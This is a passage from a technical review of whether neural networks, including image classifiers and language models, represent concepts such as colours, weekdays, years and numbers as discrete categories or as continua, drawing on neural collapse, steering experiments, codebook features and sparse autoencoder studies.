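The angles become as wide as possible, with a cosine of −1/(*C* − 1) for *C* classes. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between any two averages. With ten classes, the angle is 96 degrees. Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two trends, when complete, imply the other two if the output layer is optimal for its inputs.

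In complete collapse, the limit of within-class compression, each class occupies a single point and the space between the points is empty. This is the most extreme form of clustered occupancy. The points have the same arrangement, apart from scale and rotation, as one-hot vectors with their average subtracted. The network has in effect turned its classes into one-hot symbols, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "lorry".

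Papyan and colleagues present collapse as beneficial. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, accuracy on new images rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and image collection, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points, though it fell in two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, the hardest collection. The networks also became harder to fool with small changes to an image. Because collapse and further training happened together, these results cannot show which of them caused the gains.

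Later work has qualified the finding. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the network stops making errors. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms that collapse occurs for training images, but reports that it did not occur for test images in a network trained on ten classes of small photographs. Training images may therefore form tight clusters while new images of the same kinds of object remain spread out. Collapse is defined only in terms of the training labels, so in principle it could also occur in a network that had memorised shuffled labels, and the clusters would not correspond to anything the images had in common.

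Collapse also does not show how a network responds to intermediate inputs. Papyan and colleagues measured the representations of ordinary images, few of which lie halfway between two classes. Testing for a stepwise response would still require series of images like those from 4 to 9.

### Colour categories that nobody labelled

De Vries and colleagues studied colours, which, unlike the digits, cats and dogs, had no labels in training. Their network was a ResNet-18 that had learned to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. They adapted a match-to-sample experiment in which pigeons learned to match colours to a few samples and then saw new colours. When the experimenters changed the samples, the points where the birds switched from one choice to another stayed in similar places.

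The network's version of this experiment was the test described earlier, with shifting bands of training colours. The borders between colours moved less than they would if the representation were continuous, but more than if it were fully categorical. Across 900 newly trained output layers, the borders clustered in seven places.

A second method located the borders without using the positions from the first. It began with 100 random sets of seven borders. For each set, the researchers briefly trained a new output layer to group together two narrow bands of colour, one just inside each end of a proposed category. This task should be harder if the proposed category lay across a real border. They used the best sets to produce the next generation, with some mixing and random changes, and repeated this for 40 generations. Over 12 runs, the surviving borders closely matched the earlier ones, except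 for the one between green and turquoise. This is good evidence for the positions of the borders but not for their number, which the researchers had set to seven in advance.

The borders also mattered for more complex images. When the network classified the colour of several words among distracting words on coloured backgrounds, it made the fewest errors with colours from the middle of a category and more with colours near a border. In another test, a new output layer learned to recognise 14 kinds of drawn object, each filled with colours from one narrow band. The network still recognised most objects when their colour changed within its category, but accuracy usually dropped steeply once the colour crossed a border.

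The shape of the path around the colour circle could have created some of these borders. De Vries and colleagues used the most saturated colours a screen can show, which lie along the edges of the cube formed by red, green and blue values, and this path turns sharply at six corners. They therefore repeated the test on a smooth circle inside the cube and again found categories, although these were less clear.

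Ten people did a similar task, matching a colour on a tablet to one of seven coloured discs whose hues shifted between trials. Their category borders largely agreed with the network's, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad one for green. This suggests that people and networks may divide colours for the same reason, perhaps because colours help to identify objects. The distribution of colours in the photographs may also affect where the borders fall. When de Vries and colleagues grouped those colours with a clustering algorithm, the groups explained some of the borders.

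The ResNet never had to communicate about colours, so object recognition could be another source of colour categories. It does not replace communication as an explanation for the categories in the colour-naming games, because the networks of Chaabouni and colleagues received colours only as coordinates and had never seen an object.

### Would networks trained for other tasks do the same?

Training rewards a classifier for separating classes, which explains the separation in the output layer but only partly explains it in the hidden layers. The representation in the last hidden layer could change at a constant rate across the boundary between 4 and 9, and the network could still give the right probabilities, because the softmax would produce the sharp change. The peak in the hidden layers, its growth with depth and its absence from early convolutional layers are therefore findings about how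 networks solve the task.

The colour results weaken the objection further, because the network was trained to separate objects, not colours. Colour does help to separate objects, however, so De Vries and colleagues trained the same type of network on ImageNet photographs to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones. Some colour borders in this network also stayed in place, but they did not divide the colour circle as people and the object-trained network did. The task therefore affects which categories appear, even when the images come from the same collection. Both tasks were classification, so the comparison cannot show what a network would do without classes to learn.

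Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derive the stretching of the representation near a category boundary from the goal of identifying the category. If the goal were to report the input *x* itself, the objective would no longer include uncertainty about the category, so there would be no reason to stretch the representation more at the boundary than elsewhere. Some kind of compression may be more general, since work cited in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes a form of neural collapse in networks that predict quantities. These networks have no classes, so their representations cannot be collapsing onto one point per class.

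A direct test would train two networks with the same hidden layers on the digit series, one to classify each image as 4 or 9 and the other to report how far along the series it lies. If categories come from the classification task, only the first network should have a peak at the boundary. If both have one, the cause must lie in the images or in the networks themselves.

Language models also train with the cross-entropy loss, but their classes are tokens, so the theory predicts stretching wherever a small change in meaning greatly changes which token comes next. These places may not match the boundaries between categories that people use, such as one-digit and two-digit numbers.

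## Do language models represent numbers, days and other concepts as categories or as continua?

Language models often arrange days and years along curves, even though text names them one at a time. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B places the days of the week in calendar order around one circle and the months around another. In GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, they found the years of the twentieth century along an open curve. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots the same activations and shows that the circles also rise and fall in a third dimension.

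These plots come from principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of points varies most. Researchers call such a curve a manifold and often assume that every point on it represents a value of the concept. The point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday might then represent midnight, or uncertainty about which day it is. If a model represents days as categories, its activations should rarely fall at that point, and later layers should respond to it as they would to one day or the other.

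### How word counts can produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur near one another. For two words *i* and *j*, let *P_ij* be the share of nearby word pairs that consist of *i* and *j*, and let *P_i* and *P_j* be the share of each word on its own. The score

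*M_ij* = (*P_ij* − *P_i P_j*) / (½(*P_ij* + *P_i P_j*))

is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Word embedding models, which are among the simplest language models, learn one vector per word from such counts alone. Training adjusts the vectors until multiplying any two of them entry by entry, and adding up the results, comes as close as possible to the score for that pair.

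In Wikipedia, the score for two months or two years depends almost entirely on how far apart they are, not on where they fall in the calendar. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and they prove that it leads to circles and curves. The four seasons give a small example. Suppose that the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce every score:

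| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Spring | (0, 0.71, 0.71) |
| Summer | (−0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Autumn | (0, −0.71, 0.71) |

The first two numbers in each season's vector place the seasons in order at the corners of a square, and the third number is the same for all four. The dot product of winter and spring is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, while that of winter and summer is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

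With more words, evenly spaced around a cycle, the entries of the vectors follow sine and cosine waves. If the scores fall off exponentially with the time between words, the wave that repeats *n* times per cycle has an amplitude of about

*a_n* = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²))

where σ sets how slowly the scores fall, measured in half-cycles. For months with σ = 0.5, or three months, the once-a-year wave is 1.8 times as large as the twice-a-year wave. Principal component analysis picks out the largest wave first, so a flat plot shows a circle, and the smaller waves appear as ripples in further dimensions. Years don't repeat, and for them the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve.

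Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. Deviations from these shapes also fit the explanation. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry breaks down because so many articles discuss them. In Gemma 2, each digit is a separate token, and the representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar.

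The circle doesn't depend on months occurring together. When the researchers set the score for every pair of months to zero, the months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and the months' scores with a handful of these words are enough to recover the months' circular order.

This theory explains why curves are so common, but it doesn't show that models represent anything between the named points. The seasons form a square because of the scores for pairs of seasons, and none of those scores involves a moment between winter and spring. Likewise, the seven days would form a ring even in a model that couldn't represent the midnight between two days.

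### Distance along the curve

If each point on a curve does stand for a value, distances along it should correspond to differences between values. Modell and colleagues work out when this holds. They assume that for values close together, the cosine similarity of two representations (the cosine of the angle between them) is a function *g* of the squared distance *d*² between the values. If *d* is small, the similarity is about 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², where *g*′(0) is negative. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the similarity, so the straight-line distance is about

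√(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*

Adding up many small steps shows that the length of the curve between two representations is proportional to the distance between their values.

Suppose that each year is represented by a vector of length 1, and that the cosine similarity of two years *d* years apart is exp(−*d*²/200). Each year then adds about 0.1 to the length of the curve through these vectors, so the curve from 1900 to 1999 is about 9.9 long. But the straight-line distance from 1900 is about 1.41 to both 1950 and 1999. Cosine similarity is therefore a good measure of the time between nearby years, but it hardly measures the time between distant ones. A curve this long also has to bend through many dimensions to keep its vectors at length 1.

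In GPT-2 small, the years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. The spacing fit much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues measured time as the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when the model came out. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after calendar years had failed to fit, so it needs testing on another model.

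The theory also covers categories, predicting seven separate points for a concept with only seven possible values. The evidence for a filled curve is strongest for concepts with many values that appear in text. Modell and colleagues gave the dates from 1 January to 31 December to an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. The dates formed a loop on which distances matched the calendar with a correlation of 0.97. There are no names for values between one weekday and the next, so researchers have had to create the intermediate points themselves.

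### Steering from one day to the next

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They averaged the model's activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the resulting seven points, one per day. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities.

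They then steered the model by replacing the activation with each of 50 points along the curve from one day to another. On the way from Monday to Thursday, most of the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they steered along a straight line, which cuts across the ring, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days. The outputs were also further from the curve of normal outputs, with a total deviation of 0.93 on straight paths and 0.34 on curved ones.

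Anyone steering this model should therefore follow the curve. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model represents days as a continuum, because both curves are interpolated between seven averages and the measure of deviation depends on one of those curves. Wurgaft and colleagues also report that the distances between days along the two curves correlate at 0.99. But a staircase with equal steps has the same distances between its landings as a ramp has between the matching points, so the correlation doesn't show whether the response is stepwise or gradual.

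In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for the same model. As they moved its activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the output words changed smoothly. They found the same for concepts such as colour and temperature. They rightly present this as evidence that the curves affect the model's behaviour. It is also evidence against categories only if the probabilities changed fairly evenly, because even a steep step looks smooth at a fine enough scale.

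### Steps in the early layers

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, argue that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They put each day into 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and fitted a ring in the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues, but at layer 2. They then moved the activation of the weekday token around the ring at a constant speed. The model's later layers and its output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days.

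To measure this more directly, they calculated how fast a late layer changes when the activation at layer 2 changes slightly. The table shows this sensitivity halfway between days divided by the sensitivity at the days themselves, so a value of 1 means no difference:

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
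| Random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The regions of low sensitivity extend inwards and outwards from each day, like spokes. Earlier studies found that small changes to a network's ordinary activations tend to have little effect, so Gupta and colleagues take low sensitivity in a region as a sign that the model normally uses that region. They acknowledge that nobody knows how reliable this sign is.

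When the researchers excluded the names of days from the possible outputs, the changes in the output became smaller but still had seven peaks, so those names are not the only source of the steps. The evidence is strong for Llama and Mistral but weak for GPT-2 XL, where the ratio was above 1 only along the ring.

One explanation for the steps is that the model's input comes from a finite set of tokens. At layer 2, a model has done little more than look up the token's vector, and no token lies between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The later layers may treat an unfamiliar vector as the nearest familiar word. If so, the steps reflect how the model processes words rather than how it represents time.

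### Why one model can show both steps and a slope

Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment with the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, and got both results from the same model. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced a stepwise change, while steering at layer 28, at the position just before the model's answer, produced a smooth one.

The weekday token contains the day named in the question. Steering it changed the answer as intended in about 70 per cent of cases up to layer 14, but in none by layer 22. Steering the answer position had no such effect until layer 18, and succeeded in 83 per cent of cases by layer 31. The model has therefore mostly worked out its answer by layer 28, and a gradual change in the activation there passes almost directly into a gradual change in the probabilities. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, and the contrast between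 days and gaps grew along the way.

The smooth response is also compatible with clusters, as in the weekday dial example. The steering results of Wurgaft, Bhalla and their colleagues show that the model's last layers turn an in-between activation into a mixture of neighbouring days. But neither these results nor the steps at layer 2 show whether the model ever produces such an activation itself. To find out, researchers have to look at the activations that real text produces.

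### Is there anything between Tuesday and Wednesday?

Engels and colleagues found that words for the time of day, such as "early morning", shift a day's representation towards the previous day, and that later times shift it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that gave 22 different clock times on each day. The representations did shift, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring of days worked as a clock, with noon at the centre of each day, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the days by similar amounts.

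The model represents the time of day almost entirely in a direction at right angles to the ring of days. Gupta and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the hour it predicted. Moving the representation up to halfway to the next or previous day along the ring changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in the direction that separates early from late times made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is their most convincing result because it tests whether the space between days represents something specific, the time of day, and also shows where the model represents it instead.

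The other candidate is uncertainty, which would fit the mixed probabilities in the steering experiments. The researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly each favoured one day over the other. As the two days became equally likely, the activations stayed close to one day's spoke and moved towards the centre, by 21 to 27 per cent of their distance from it, rather than around the ring. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke.

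Averaging the activations for each level of uncertainty would have hidden this split. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly, so the evidence comes mainly from days two or three apart.

Gupta and colleagues analysed 32,799 excerpts of web text, each ending in the name of a day. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so there were no clear clusters. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. Different contexts moved all seven days in the same direction and sometimes changed the size of the ring, but hardly rotated it. After the researchers subtracted the average of each excerpt's seven versions, the typical distance fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters were visible in the plot.

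The plot is better evidence than the measured distance that the gaps between days are empty. If activations filled the ring evenly, with each day taking a seventh of it, their typical distance from the day's average would be 0.26 radii, not much more than the measured 0.23. However, part of the measured distance is towards or away from the centre rather than around the ring, and an evenly filled ring would have no visible gaps. The share of activations near the midpoints between days would show whether the gaps are empty.

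The clusters are also partly a product of the input, since every excerpt ended in one of seven words. It is more informative that context did not rotate the ring, although it could have. The evidence for weekdays therefore favours categories, but ones relative to a context. Without accounting for the surrounding text, the clusters would overlap in the raw activations.

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because they have discrete values. Their study doesn't extend to concepts such as colour. It also doesn't show that the circle is meaningless, because the order of the days around it is real. But the researchers cite a 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate.

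### Numbers on either side of 10 and 100

Unlike days, whole numbers go on indefinitely, but their written form changes abruptly at 10 and at 100. Cacioli tested whether this change divides numbers into categories inside six language models, and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. The main test was the similarity analysis that compares a logarithmic scale with and without a boost at the boundary. The table shows how much the boost raised the rank correlation with the models' own distances, and whether each model could say which numbers had one digit and which had two:

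| Model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at hot/cold | Names the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | −0.062 | No |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.032 | 0.305 | −0.069 | Not testable |
| Mistral 7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | −0.038 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | −0.027 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | −0.009 | Yes |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | −0.039 | No |

In all six models, the boost improved the match at 10 and at 100 at every layer in the main analysis (15 to 23 layers per model). At 15, where the written form doesn't change, it made the match worse in all six. At 150 it improved the match by only 0.01 to 0.04. The boundary effect is therefore real in these models, even if its exact size is uncertain.

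The representations stretch between 9 and 10 but do not split cleanly there. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between neighbouring numbers, whereas the equivalent ratio around 15 was close to 1. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found similar stretching near the borders between classes in image classifiers.

The boost may have helped more at 100 partly because the logarithmic scale describes those numbers poorly. Even with the boost, the scale matched the models less well at 100 than at 10, with best correlations of 0.32 to 0.68 compared with 0.70 to 0.96.

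### Is written form the cause?

Cacioli attributes the boundary to written form rather than knowledge of categories, partly because the boost did not improve the fit at the boundary between hot and cold, which the study placed at about 22 °C. But "hot" has no fixed threshold, and the temperatures ran from −20 to 100 degrees, crossing zero and 10, where the written form changes. A break at 10 would make a boost at 22 fit worse, even if the models separated hot from cold. A better test would use a concept with a sharp boundary where the written form does not change.

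Another experiment replaced numbers with invented words such as "blicket". When the prompt gave no information about the words' order, the boost made almost no difference. When the prompt listed them in order, the boost raised the correlation by 0.004 to 0.017, less than for real numbers in every model. Order alone therefore produces at most a weak boundary.

It is less clear which aspect of the written form matters. Four of the models use more tokens for 10 than for 9, while the two Llama models use one token for each. Cacioli concludes that a change in the number of tokens isn't necessary but enlarges the effect. The results at 100 don't fit this well, because the Llama models gained more there than three of the four models whose token count increases. Word statistics could also be a cause. If one-digit numbers occur in different contexts from two-digit numbers, the translation symmetry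 that Karkada and colleagues describe would break at 10, and the curve would be distorted there, as it is at the world wars. Counting how often numbers on either side of 10 occur together would test this.

### Can the models name and use the boundary?

When Cacioli asked which numbers had one digit and which had two, Gemma's answers switched sharply at 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12. The other models' answers never switched. The models that could name the categories did not have stronger boundaries in their representations, which suggests that naming categories and representing their boundaries are separate abilities. But six models are few for such a comparison, and some wrong answers may come from trouble with the question, as Mistral's answers depended mainly on the order of the options. All six models date from 2024 and have fewer than 10 billion weights, so the other models' failure to name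 a simple category is weak evidence about current models.

Cacioli compared the models' confidence because their accuracy was too high for the classic test of discrimination. Confidence was slightly higher for pairs that crossed the boundary than for equally distant pairs that didn't, though not for the closest pairs, where categorical perception should be easiest to see.

The evidence from steering is mixed on whether the model uses the boundary. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, steering from one-digit towards two-digit numbers changed confidence by 0.62 at layer 5, but by only 0.02 at layer 16 and 0.06 at layer 23, near the layers where the geometry was clearest.

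The decline may be partly due to the method, because the length of the push varied from layer to layer and random pushes of the same length also had less effect in later layers. Pushing along the boundary direction had 70 times the effect of a random push at layer 5, 11 times at layer 16 and 34 times at layer 23, so the direction still had a small but specific influence in the later layers. The model may also have finished comparing the numbers by then, just as steering the weekday token stopped working once the answer had formed elsewhere.

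### When the quantity itself is continuous

Days and whole numbers reach a model as separate tokens, so they can't show how it represents a continuous quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied one such quantity, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn at random from the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. It had in effect estimated the mean and the spread, and the researchers call this estimate its belief. Unlike the numbers in the list, the mean is not a token and can take any value.

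The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100. The activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation produced another curve, and models from two other families had similar curves.

Linear probes distinguished the nine means with 87 per cent accuracy at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. This accuracy alone is as consistent with nine separate categories as with a continuum. But the probes for neighbouring means were similar, and combining the probes for 300 and 400 closely approximated the probe for 350. There is no reason to expect probes for unrelated categories, such as cats and horses, to combine in this way. The model therefore seems to represent the mean as a position on a scale.

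Steering experiments supported this. When Sarfati and colleagues moved an activation in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions at the halfway point were centred near 500 but spread too widely. When they moved it along the curve instead, the mean changed and the spread stayed close to 100.

In another experiment, the source of the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predictions soon centred on the new mean, but their spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations therefore passed through the space between the two beliefs without any steering, but they left the curve and went through a state of greater uncertainty on the way.

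Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar result in a small video model, which they trained to predict the next frame in a simulation of a car in a valley, where the car can be at any position. When they moved the model's activations along the fitted curve, the car in the resulting frames drove steadily up the hill, but when they moved the activations in a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

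Quantities such as the mean of a list of numbers are better candidates for continua than weekdays, because the values in between occur in the data. But Sarfati and colleagues steered only the last layer, where steering between weekdays also changes the output smoothly, so steering an early layer might still change the output in steps. A researcher could check this by steering an early layer from a mean of 300 to a mean of 350 and comparing the activation at the halfway point with the activation for a real list whose mean is 325.

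## Does discrete structure make a network easier to interpret?

An activation vector has no obvious units to interpret. It contains thousands of numbers, few of which are ever exactly zero, and a single neuron (one position in the vector) often responds to several unrelated things. One cause is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. If the network's state were a selection from a finite list, a researcher could name each item, count how often it occurs, and switch it on to see what changes. Researchers can get such a list by retraining the network to use one, as with codebook features, or by using a sparse autoencoder to translate the activations of the unchanged network into one.

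### Retraining a network to use a codebook

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, worked with transformers, the usual type of language model. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens and a feedforward block processes each token separately. The researchers gave these components codebooks, typically with 10,000 entries each. A component with a codebook works in three steps:

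1. It compares its output with every entry by cosine similarity.
2. It selects the *k* most similar entries.
3. It passes on the sum of those entries in place of the original output.

With *k* = 8, the component can transmit at most 91 bits per token, compared with 16,384 bits for 1,024 ordinary 16-bit numbers. The researchers then trained the whole model further, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients back through the selection step.

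Their first test used a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, each of which leads to ten others with equal probability. A small transformer read sequences of states digit by digit and learned to continue them. A randomly chosen state would be a valid continuation 10 per cent of the time.

| Components with codebooks | *k* | Valid continuations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
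| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 128 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the network with codebooks on both components and *k* = 1, the version that was easiest to interpret but worst at the task. Some entries in its feedforward codebooks were active only at the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 in 40. These entries detected states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best neuron at the same recall. Other entries represented a state followed by a particular digit. There are 686 such combinations and only 128 neurons in a layer, so the codebook separated features that the neurons could represent only in superposition.

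The entries also affected the output. Replacing the feedforward entries for one state with those for another made the network's predictions almost the same as if it had read the other state. In later layers, however, several states often shared an entry, usually because similar digits followed them.

On Wikipedia text, an ordinary model with 410 million weights predicted 50.5 per cent of tokens correctly. With codebooks on its attention heads and *k* = 8, it predicted 46.7 per cent, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million weights. The researchers looked for entries that stayed active through most of a passage, and picked by hand those that seemed to represent its topic. Activating the entries for football in place of all others in the same codebooks raised the share of generated passages that mentioned football from 7.5 to 95 per cent. For songs, the share rose from 20 to 85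 per cent.

On ordinary text, the entries were on average over 30 per cent more precise than neurons at detecting patterns such as years beginning with 2. This comparison is less convincing because the researchers chose entries that looked interpretable and then wrote the patterns to match them.

A researcher who reads a codebook's entries learns about the retrained model, which may work differently from the original. In one control experiment, Tamkin and colleagues froze the Wikipedia model and trained only the codebooks, and accuracy fell to 31.2 per cent. In another, they trained the codebooks only to reproduce the original activations, and accuracy fell to 28.4 per cent. The model therefore had to change substantially to work with the codebooks.

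This work is now mainly of historical interest. In the same year, two other teams applied sparse autoencoders to language models. That approach became more common, partly because it doesn't require a new model. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders with millions of features. Bhalla and colleagues cite uses including debugging deployed networks and finding candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

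### What a sparse autoencoder does to a circle

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector *x* as a sum of learned directions *d_i*, called features, each multiplied by a strength *z_i*:

*x* ≈ Σ_*i* *z_i d_i*, with *z_i* ≥ 0

Training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty for using many features or large strengths, such as λ Σ *z_i*. The penalty makes most strengths zero for any one input. The list of features is finite, but each strength can take any positive value, so only part of the description is discrete.

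Suppose a concept lies on a circle of radius 1, as the time of day might. Four features pointing east, north, west and south can reproduce every point. The point at 30 degrees, for example, is 0.87 of east plus 0.50 of north. But a longer list makes the penalty smaller, because each point then lies closer to one of the features. The table assumes ideal strengths that reproduce every point exactly:

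| Features | Each is active over | Strengths at 30° | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 0.87 and 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 90° | 0.37 and 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.00 | 1.01 |

If 24 features represent the time of day, each covers a narrow range that is easy to label, such as "around two in the morning". But a list of these labels doesn't show that the features form a circle, or that the network represents time as continuous. The number of apparent categories depends on how many features the researcher allowed, even though the circle has no gaps.

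Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder *captures* a manifold if one small group of features reproduces all of it, as the four compass directions do. It *tiles* the manifold if different features cover different regions. They divide tiling into shattering, where the regions barely overlap, and dilution, where many redundant features overlap and no small group is enough.

They prove that an ideal encoder will capture a manifold if a group of *k* features spans the *k* dimensions the manifold occupies, the reconstruction error is low, and no two features in the whole dictionary have a similarity of 1/(2*k* − 1) or more. The similarity limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that bends through six dimensions. A single pair of near-duplicate features breaks the similarity condition, so the theorem gives little reassurance about large dictionaries. The encoder in a real autoencoder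 is also not ideal.

In artificial data made from 48 known shapes, the autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. They split the shapes among unrelated groups of features when fewer could be active, and produced redundant features when more could.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They found dilution for concepts such as days, years and colours, with reconstruction improving even as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Many features for years responded to the last digit, so each was active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. The model's tokenizer may contribute to this pattern, since it splits 1984 into "198" and "4".

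An autoencoder can therefore preserve a curve while making it hard to recognise. The researchers suggest that this explains why different training runs give different features, why steering with one feature often works badly, and why automatic labels can be misleading. The explanation fits their results, but they did not test whether capturing a manifold removes these problems.

The researchers also tried to regroup features that belong to the same concept. Their method estimates whether each pair of features tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for the effects of all other features. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a group for imprecise measurement in scientific text that the researchers had not looked for. Grouping features by comparing their directions worked poorly. The researchers compared the two methods on only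 three concepts with three features each, and they describe such regrouping as a workaround.

### Can common continua crowd out rare features?

Tiling could also affect which concepts get onto the list at all. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about how many features to spend on each concept. If concept *i* occurs in a share *p_i* of inputs, and spending *n_i* features on it leaves an average error of *L_i*(*n_i*), the total to minimise is

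Σ_*i* *p_i L_i*(*n_i*)

A concept that is simply present or absent needs one feature, and extra features don't help. If every concept were like this, an autoencoder with *N* features would learn the *N* most common concepts. With a continuum, extra features can keep helping. In the circle example, going from 8 to 24 features lowers the average sum of strengths by 0.049. With λ = 0.1 and a circle that occurs in a tenth of inputs, each of the 16 extra features lowers the total by about 0.00003. Learning a concept that occurs once in 100,000 inputs lowers it by 0.000009, so the autoencoder can lower the total more by dividing the circle more finely.

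Michaud and colleagues show when this becomes severe. They assume that the frequency of the *i*th most common concept is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that the error for each concept falls in proportion to *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts learned grows only as

*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an autoencoder ten times as large would learn only five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single continuum, an autoencoder with 100 million features learned 3 million concepts.

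Whether this happens in practice is unresolved. When the artificial data varied in strength as well as position, so that the points filled a ring instead of a thin circle, the autoencoders learned only about two features per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider such data more realistic and call this result the strongest argument against the danger. They also found few near-duplicate features in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, apart from some whose duplicate was never active. Bhalla and colleagues later found tiling in Llama, which weakens the argument from the ring data because real activations also vary in strength. But the tiling doesn't show that the autoencoders missed rare concepts.

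### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows what a reader gains from each kind of description. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model isn't given the lengths of its tokens. If a line can hold 50 characters and 42 are used, only eight are left, so "aluminum.", which takes ten with the space before it, has to go on the next line. To predict this, the model must track how many characters the current line has used, work out the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining room with the length of the next word.

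The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million features, obtained with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Ten of the features responded to the number of characters so far. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and features for higher counts had wider ranges. At most counts, two of the features were active.

This overlap suggested a continuum. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of its variation in six dimensions. The ten features together reproduced the curve well, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line. Removing that part had a large effect only where a new line was due.

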